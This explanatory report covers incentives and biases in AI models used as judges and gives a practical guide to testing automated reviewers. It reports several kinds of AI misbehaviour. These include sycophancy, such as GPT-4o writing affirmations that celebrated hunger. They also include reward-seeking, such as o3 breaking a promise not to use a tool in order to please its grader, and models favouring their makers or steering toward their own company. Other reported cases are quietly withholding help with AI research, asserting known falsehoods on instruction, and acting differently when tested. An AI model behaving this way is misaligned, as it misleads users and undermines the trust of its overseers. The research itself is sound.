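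AI tools add to this conflict because the audit firm also chooses, and often builds, the tool. In the 2025 review, firms preferred tools from their own international networks, and most would rather build a new tool than buy one. A firm that has paid for a tool has a reason to approve it and have its staff use it. False alarms take hours to check and annoy the client, while a missed misstatement may never be discovered. A firm that adjusts its tool in response to complaints will therefore tend to hear about false alarms and make the tool less sensitive. Firms could do this without being dishonest, and the FRC didn't report finding that any had.

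The FRC has addressed a related risk, that auditors will use AI to sell other services. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes a warning to firms not to overhype their technology for this purpose. The warning relates to FRC guidance, published on 16 November 2026, on what auditors may share with the companies they audit. Like the guidance on AI tools, this guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new ones.

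*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) explains that an auditor may use AI to find and report a weakness in a company's financial controls, which is part of the job. The risk to independence is greater if the auditor regularly offers findings on unrelated subjects, especially from technology the company doesn't have, because an outsider might see this as a demonstration meant to win future work.

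The guidance also covers auditors who let a company use their technology to produce its own findings. Suppose a company uses its auditor's AI tool to look for errors in its sales records and corrects whatever the tool flags. The auditor then has to judge whether those records are reliable. If the tool misses a certain kind of error, the company won't correct it, and an auditor who runs the same tool will probably miss it too.

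## How developers' incentives shape a model's judgment

An audit firm that builds its own AI tool has a reason to approve it. Similarly, a company that makes a language model wants people to enjoy using the model and keep coming back, and would rather the model didn't speak badly of the company. Either incentive could affect the model's judgment, even if nobody at the company intends it to.

### How training comes to reward agreement

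A language model first learns to predict text, and then its developer trains it further to give useful answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the company rates them using several reward signals, which are scores for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Some ratings come from people, and others can come from software, including other models. Training then makes the model more likely to give highly rated answers.

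People often like being agreed with. If agreeable answers get slightly better ratings over many thousands of conversations, the model will become more agreeable, so sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it.

The result depends on how much weight each signal has. Suppose someone asks whether their business plan is any good, and the model can write a frank answer or a flattering one. The company's main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins:

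frank: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.72

flattering: (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.58

If each signal counts for half, the frank answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70, so training now favours flattery. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes this kind of shift happened in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked in trials

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it wrote.

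The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't say how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is only a likely cause.

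In OpenAI's tests before release, the updated model did well on standard questions about subjects such as maths and coding, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which suggested that they liked it. But thumbs ratings were also part of what the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to earn them by flattery would do well in this trial too.

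Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try new versions early.

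### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

A model that seeks high ratings from users will try to please them. But much of a model's training uses automated graders, such as programs that test the code it writes. A model could learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

It is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the job properly will behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, graders rewarded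 a compact way of writing lists in code and users preferred a longer one. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured:

grader gap = rate of compact code when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

If the first copy used the compact style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users' preferences would have a negative gap. The documents had to describe graders and users as having opposite preferences, because a model that learned only what graders liked might infer that users liked it too.

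Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using 14 programming tests. On average, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The model's preferences among the other parties changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

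A further experiment made the choice more serious. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

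| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. It then mostly kept its promise, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

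The method also gave sensible results on models whose preferences the researchers knew. For example, the grader gap of an OpenAI open model rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained it to cheat on tests. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

The versions of o3 in this study had no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released. They also wrote code rather than judging other work. If AI judges have the same tendency, they will give the verdict they expect their own grader to reward. That verdict would be correct only to the extent that the grader could tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

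### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a contested question. The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) documented the behaviour. When he asked about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched Musk's posts and wrote that it was "looking at his views to see if they guide the answer", as quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

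xAI's explanation was that a user who asked "What do you think?" set off a chain of reasoning. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison had already suggested something similar and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

xAI first added a note to Grok 4's system prompt saying that searching for Musk's views was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company then told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

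If xAI's account is right, Grok deferred to Musk without being told to, because it had information about who made it and treated its maker's opinion as its own. xAI has since instructed the model not to do this, but a model can still favour its maker without searching for its maker's views.

### Whether models go easy on their makers

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models play down their makers' scandals. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss the stories, using 25 prompts. AI judges scored how favourable each answer was.

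A model may be gentle about its maker because it is gentle about everyone, or because that company's scandals are minor. The study's measure, called partiality, allows for both. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a company's models score 0.60 on stories about their maker and 0.50 on the rest, while other companies' models score 0.45 and 0.50 on the same stories. The partiality is roughly:

(0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15

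| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The study found that models from the first four companies favoured their makers, but it found no such effect for the other three. At each of those four companies, the newest and most capable model showed the least favouritism. Newer models may really be less biased, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested.

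Finke and Casper don't know why the bias exists. A company could have trained it in deliberately or caused it by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing, which probably speaks well of the company. A model could also have come to protect its maker's reputation without either influence. Anthropic's published principles ask Claude to be careful about harming the company's reputation through its own actions, and a model might apply that instruction too broadly.

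The evidence for favouritism is weaker when models grade work than when they discuss the news. Finke and Casper found no favouritism in the AI judges that scored the answers, but the judges didn't know which company's model had written each one.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favour answers attributed to their own developer's models. They gave two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a file with four answers to each question and asked for the best one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, so an unbiased judge would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and the one labelled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time. Codex treated those two labels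 equally on proofs, but on general questions each agent preferred its own company's label.

Both agents also preferred the labels of stronger models to those of weaker ones, so part of the effect may come from the agents guessing at quality. But the agents' own ratings of the models' abilities didn't explain their preference between Opus 3 and GPT-4o. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

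Betley and colleagues found a similar bias in advice. In their test scenario, a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. When the better-paid job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results aren't a fair basis for ranking the companies.

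*Value Leakage* also found that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic. This result is open to doubt because, as a commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out, Gemini also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic, although there is no obvious reason for Google's model to favour that company. Some of Claude's shift may therefore reflect a view of Anthropic that other models share.

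Developers have started to publish their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model graded records of bad behaviour, such as misleading a user. The model graded more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude was responsible. Anthropic calls this bias clear but small. *Section 4b*, a summary of an earlier system card, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and a larger one for the older Haiku 4.5.

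Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports no meaningful favouritism when Claude Code and Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code under different authors' names. So current AI judges seem to favour their makers slightly in some settings and not at all in others, and a false note from an expert has a much larger effect.

### Choosing the judge

A company can also get a flattering result from a judge that has no bias. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of five benchmarks has an even chance of putting either one ahead. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one benchmark favours a given company is:

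1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

A company can run several tests of its model and publish only the one with the most favorable result. Testing the judges for bias wouldn't reveal this selection, because every judge may have been fair. To detect it, a reader would have to know which other tests the company had run.

A company that designs its own test has even more freedom. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness, in which models answered paired requests from the left and the right. *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company acknowledged there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. Anthropic published the results even though its two Claude models, at 95%, scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*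 reports that the company also repeated the grading with other judges, including GPT-5. That guards against a judge that favours Claude, but it can't show whether the questions suited Claude.

The same concern applies to safety tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's worry that Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself, had done much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6.

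A model may even choose which model acts as judge. Free Systems asked Claude Code and Codex to design systems for tasks like settling contract disputes and to name a model as the final authority. When the prompt listed no candidates, each almost always chose its own company's model. When the prompt recommended a rival, Codex usually followed the recommendation, but Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, still chose Claude 92% of the time.

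Opus 4.6 appointed Claude only 7% of the time when the researchers used it directly, without Claude Code. The preference therefore came mainly from the software and instructions Anthropic put around the model rather than from its training. Free Systems found a likely cause in a related experiment, where Claude Code cited a built-in guide to Anthropic's programming tools as a reason to choose them. A company may include such a guide simply to make its product work well.

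### What poor judgment costs a developer

Developers also have good reasons to make their models' judgments reliable. A business that uses a model to check code or invoices loses money when the model is wrong, and can switch to a competitor. Willison said of Grok that people who buy software don't want surprises like a search for Musk's opinions.

Developers can respond quickly to public complaints. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and xAI changed Grok's prompt within a week of its release. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would quietly give less help with some AI research, in about 0.03% of its traffic. Researchers were outraged and the company dropped the policy, according to Willison (2026).

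But people noticed the flattery and the searches because both were visible, and Anthropic had announced its own policy. Nobody would notice a partiality of 0.04 in an ordinary conversation, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to find it. Customers also have less reason to complain about a bias they enjoy, as OpenAI's trial users showed. Competition is therefore more likely to correct a judge that makes obvious mistakes than one that slightly favors its user or its maker.

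### How sycophantic models are now

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. The classifier flagged 9% of the conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted by Willison. On these subjects, a model has few facts with which to counter what the user wants to hear.

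Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, sycophancy fell markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, while discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. A model can overcorrect, and a test for flattery would miss this because an AI judge that found fault with everything would score well on it.

In Anthropic's September tests, which ran about 4,100 investigations with other models playing the user, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models. But it did worse than other recent Claude models on a separate test of honesty under pressure. It was more willing to assert something it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, when the system prompt told it to and it judged that the claim would do little harm. A model can therefore become less eager to please its user while becoming more obedient to whoever writes its instructions, and the person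 who writes an AI judge's instructions often wants a particular verdict.

Models may also behave better because they know they are being tested. Anthropic reports that in 43% of test records for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic hasn't said how much this changes the results, or in which direction, so its sycophancy scores may make the models look franker than they are with ordinary users.

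## How to test an automated reviewer before relying on it

A developer's published figures for sycophancy or favouritism come from the developer's own test cases, and a judge that does well on those may do badly on other work. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, one judge's rank changed by 15 places between benchmarks. Anyone who plans to rely on an AI judge should therefore test it on the kind of work it will review.

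Suppose a travel company's chatbot drafts replies to customers, and the company wants an AI judge to check them. Replies that pass will go straight to the customer, and a staff member will read the rest.

### Define the decision

The company first has to decide what the judge should check for. Two careful people with the refund policy in front of them would usually agree on whether a reply promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, but they could argue forever about whether the reply is good. The question DOGE used to screen grants would have failed at this stage, because nobody had defined DEI.

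The company also needs to know how much money or staff time it loses to each kind of error. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts wrongly promise a refund, each of these that reaches a customer costs £500, and each sound reply the judge rejects takes two minutes of staff time.

| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | Sound replies rejected | Wrong promises sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
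| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 89.5% | 95 | 10 |
| Strict | 80% | 90% | 80.5% | 190 | 5 |

The strict judge is less accurate, but it saves £2,500 in exchange for about three extra hours of reading.

### Collect cases with known answers

The company then needs replies for which it already knows the right verdict. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten wrong promises, and a judge that generally misses a quarter of such promises would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. If the judge catches 60 out of 60, the company can be fairly confident that the judge misses fewer than 5% of wrong promises. To get 60, the company will probably have to search its records for more or write some itself.

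People usually supply the correct verdicts for testing an automated reviewer. For example, *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back when they should, used an automated judge to decide whether an agent had held back from a task. Two of the researchers checked the judge's verdicts over three rounds and revised its instructions as they went. Three people then independently labelled 200 responses, and the judge disagreed with the majority on only four. In all four, it wrongly decided that the agent had held back.

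Revising a prompt can fit it too closely to the cases that exposed its faults, so the final test should use new cases. In a second round, three annotators from outside the research team labelled 80 responses to new tasks. The judge disagreed with them on two responses, one in each direction.

### Plant errors in good work

If you damage a copy of a good answer, you know which version is better without asking an expert. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses this to test AI judges automatically. It damages the copy by cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, removing names or adding repeated sentences. The judge then compares the copy with the original in both orders. Adding repeated sentences also tests for verbosity bias, because it makes the worse answer longer.

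KC tried this on a small Qwen model with ten answers in each of four languages. Two levels of damage and two orders gave 200 verdicts per language:

| Language | Chose the original (ties excluded) | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

A company that tested this judge only in English would have missed how much worse it was in Swahili. The figures are rough, though. Each padding figure comes from only 40 verdicts, so the gap between English and Hindi is 3 verdicts versus 10.

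The software that alters the answers can also fail to make them worse. It finds names partly by looking for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, and it can't change the numbers in an answer that contains none. If the two versions are nearly identical, neither verdict is right, so someone should read a sample of the altered answers before trusting the scores.

The same method works on records of what an AI agent did. If the agent had to find the weather in Paris, the damaged record might show it looking up "siraP", calling a tool that doesn't exist or stopping halfway.

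Planted errors are often cruder than real ones, and KC acknowledges that the test leaves out subtle factual mistakes. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. A judge that overlooks a missing ending will probably overlook a misleading sentence too, but noticing the missing ending doesn't guarantee that it will catch subtler errors.

### Count both kinds of error

The company can now run the judge on its labelled replies and work out the two rates. It should do this separately for each language and type of request, since a good average can hide a group of cases on which the judge is useless.

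A test should separately count the verdicts that the software can't read. In Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on students' code, 9.7% of the verdicts were initially missing or unreadable. Repairing most of them cut the largest error in the majority vote's estimates from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points, without any change to the judges.

A careless rule for handling unreadable verdicts can also make a method look better or worse than it is. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their software had recorded every unreadable verdict in the opening round as a vote for answer A and hadn't saved the original text, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

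### Repeat the runs

A single run doesn't show how stable a reviewer's verdicts are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The figure was 23.6% for about half the questions and 2.9% for the rest. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of these changes may reflect position bias rather than chance.

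Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Newer judges also differ widely in stability at that setting. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four of them ten times each. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 0.1% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. A company therefore can't assume that its own judge is stable at temperature zero.

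A majority vote over several runs gives more consistent verdicts than a single run. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Yagubyan counts the mismatches as incorrect verdicts, but the 50-run majority can itself be wrong.

Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times. On Yagubyan's hardest questions, even 50 runs weren't enough for a stable majority, so the travel company would do better to have a person review replies with unstable verdicts than to keep rerunning the judge.

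### Change one irrelevant detail at a time

Next, the company can make counterfactual pairs from its own replies, for example by changing the customer's name or adding a note that a manager has approved the draft. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the company should subtract the rate at which they change when the same prompt is repeated. Lukassen and colleagues also added a neutral note saying that an answer's author is a software engineer, to measure how much adding any sentence affects the verdict.

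Tests that ask a judge to compare two answers should add each cue, such as an emotional tone, to the better answer as well as to the worse one. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model (a cheap kind of judge that returns only probabilities) fell from 99% to 42%. Adding emotion only to the worse answer would have hidden this bias against emotional answers, and adding citations only to the worse answer can hide a bias against citations in the same way.

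Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the decision. An angry tone makes a reply to a customer worse, but it doesn't make a sum in the reply wrong. A judge that only checks refunds should ignore the tone and leave it for another check.

The test should also include changes that should alter the verdict, because a judge that passes everything will give the same verdict whatever the customer's name is. Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better answer and counted it as a fault if the judge still preferred that answer.

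*MAWILE* (2026), which describes a tool for running these tests, points out that a judge that passes all of them may still be applying the wrong rubric. Any remedy also needs testing for both kinds of error, since the one-line warning against deferring to experts prevented useful corrections as well as harmful ones.

### Search for biases that nobody has listed

A tester can change only the details that come to mind. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for others. They began with seven known biases and repeated these steps up to four times:

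1. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a known bias, while trying to keep the answer's substance the same.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices.
3. The judge explains its mistaken choices in more depth, which tends to bring out further faulty reasoning.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, suggests new biases and merges duplicates.
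5. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to appeal to each suggested bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

The biases found this way included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word. The search found 48 biases in a very small Qwen model and 19 in one about nine times larger. It found 29 in Llama 3.1 8B, and rewriting answers to appeal to those biases raised the error rate from 41.7% to 52.5% on average.

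The number of biases found is weaker evidence than the rise in errors. The rule in step 5 accepts any increase, so a rewrite with no real effect could pass about half the time by chance. A rewrite might also make an answer more persuasive in ways unrelated to the bias. Lai and colleagues checked that longer or altered answers didn't explain their results. A stricter test would also compare each rewrite with a neutral one and require a minimum effect.

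They also built a harder benchmark from such rewrites, on which four of five powerful models did no better than guessing. They designed the benchmark to mislead judges, so it doesn't show how often those models would misjudge ordinary work. For the travel company, the search is most useful as a source of ideas for new counterfactual pairs.

### Retest when anything changes

A newer or larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed only the judge. On the LLMBar test set, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and the next size up. But on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the smallest model scored 78% and the largest scored 77%, despite having nearly 19 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four successive releases from the company MiniMax showed no reliable improvement from one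 to the next on any of four test sets.

Two judges with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. If each is right on 90 of 100 replies, they could disagree on as many as 20, so the company should compare their verdicts case by case. Ayyagari predicted 15 results between pairs of models, based on factors such as their generation and public rankings. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held with every judge used to test them.

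A new prompt needs the same testing. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. Each majority came from only 20 runs, so chance may explain some of those changes.

The company should therefore record the exact model and prompt, keep its labelled cases and run them again after any change. The old judge may become unavailable, as happened when a cloud service withdrew a Gemini model that Ayyagari had planned to test. The company also needs new labels if its refund policy changes, even if the judge stays the same.

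### Why a panel of judges adds little

Adding judges seems an obvious way to reduce errors. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often:

0.8³ + (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) ≈ 90%

If all three reviewers make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one reviewer alone, so the company gains no accuracy by paying for the other two.

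Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close the members of real panels come to making independent mistakes. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the models had made mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other test sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

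Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *k* = 9 judges and *r* = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because this number can never exceed 1 / *r*, or about 2.6.

Some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where the judges chose between two answers. A company without labelled cases wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still protect it from relying on the worst.

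Using copies of one model helps even less. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a panel of three copies and 48.2% as a panel of five. Mixing different kinds of judge doesn't always help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines mistakes that Jev, a typed decision model, made with high confidence. In 82 of 83 such cases, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer.

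*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), however, describes a system that picks a different panel for each case, and it beat both the best single judge and fixed panels. It takes advantage of judges being good at different tasks, which a fixed panel with equal votes can't do.

Adding a different kind of check is likely to help more than adding another reviewer. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's members are likely to miss the same factual errors, and sends risky approvals to be checked against sources. The travel company could use ordinary code to look up whether a ticket is refundable.

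### Correct the pass rate for known errors

Sometimes the company only wants to know what share of its chatbot's replies are sound. It can find out by rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's average pass rate, in which *t* is the true share. Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives:

reported pass rate = (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1) × *t* + (1 − true negative rate)

Solving for *t* gives the true pass rate:

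*t* = (reported pass rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge's true positive rate is 0.96 and its true negative rate is 0.25, about the level of many judges in Jain and colleagues' study. If it passes 90% of the replies:

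*t* = (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21 ≈ 71%

Nearly three in ten replies are flawed, although the judge rejected only one in ten.

This estimate is fragile because the denominator is small. The judge would pass 75% of the replies if all of them were flawed and 96% if all were sound, so true rates from 0% to 100% correspond to a range of only 21 points in the reported pass rate. An error of one point in the reported pass rate therefore moves the estimate by almost five points. The estimate would be 62.5% if the true negative rate were 0.20 instead of 0.25, and 77% if it were 0.30.

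Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Write *P* for the reported pass rate, *n* for the number of replies judged, *a* for the true positive rate, measured on *m₁* sound replies, and *b* for the true negative rate, measured on *m₀* flawed ones:

variance of *t* = [*P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m₀* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m₁*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

With 1,000 replies judged and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the 95% interval is 71% plus or minus 20 points. A judge with a true negative rate of 0.90 would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

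The company could instead ignore the judge, label a random 200 of the replies by hand and get an interval of plus or minus 6 points, so the weak judge is worse than no judge for this purpose. Lee and colleagues found something similar for seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on chatbot answers. Correcting the judges with human labels gave less precise results than using the labels alone. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to make the correction worthwhile.

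### Use error rates from similar cases

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new replies contain a different share of flawed ones, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same, which they may not. For example, if the true negative rate on the new replies were really 0.60, a reported pass rate of 90% would mean 89% were sound, not 71%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator of the correction was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

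The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates wrongly widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A method that relies more on human labels for each model's own answers correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true gap.

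Fiedler recommends reporting each model's error rates and denominator, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the denominator is small or differs between models. An estimate below zero or above 100% is another warning that the error rates may not apply to the cases being reviewed.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, an assumption that Lee and colleagues state openly. Small labelling errors can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are sound and 100 are flawed, and people mislabel 5% of each group. They will label 140 replies as flawed, of which 95 really are. A perfect judge would reject exactly those 95 and pass the other 45, so its true negative rate would appear to be:

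95 / 140 ≈ 68%

Rechecking the cases where the judge and the label disagree would correct many of these mistakes, but the company should also recheck some where they agree.

Labels also can't show whether a judge is better than the people who supplied them. On one of Yang and colleagues' test sets, the best judge had a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for human annotators. The judge may have been more accurate than a typical annotator, or just good at predicting the annotators' shared mistakes.

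Sometimes there is no single right answer. If half the company's staff think a reply is too blunt, a majority label hides the disagreement. The company could find such cases by having several people label each reply independently. It could then make the criterion more precise, or accept that the judge can only predict what most of its staff would think.

### When the judge should leave a case to a person

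A judge doesn't have to decide every case. In *SCOPE* (2026), the judge compares two answers in both orders and abstains when its combined preference is too uncertain. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate among the remaining verdicts, and the method uses labelled cases to set the uncertainty threshold.

Suppose the company will accept errors in up to 5% of the judge's verdicts. It picks a confidence threshold in advance, then tests the judge on 200 labelled replies where the judge's confidence is above that threshold. The judge makes four mistakes, or 2%. The company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 4.5%, so the threshold meets its limit. If the judge had made one mistake in 50 replies, the error rate would also be 2%, but the upper limit would be about 9%, and the company would need more labelled replies or a stricter threshold.

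Sending every uncertain case to staff can be expensive. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second way of judging uncertain cases before abstaining, which lets the system decide more cases within the same error limit. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has the judge return a shortlist that very probably contains the best answer, and pick a winner only when it can meet a reliability test. When it can't, a person may have to compare only two answers instead of ten.

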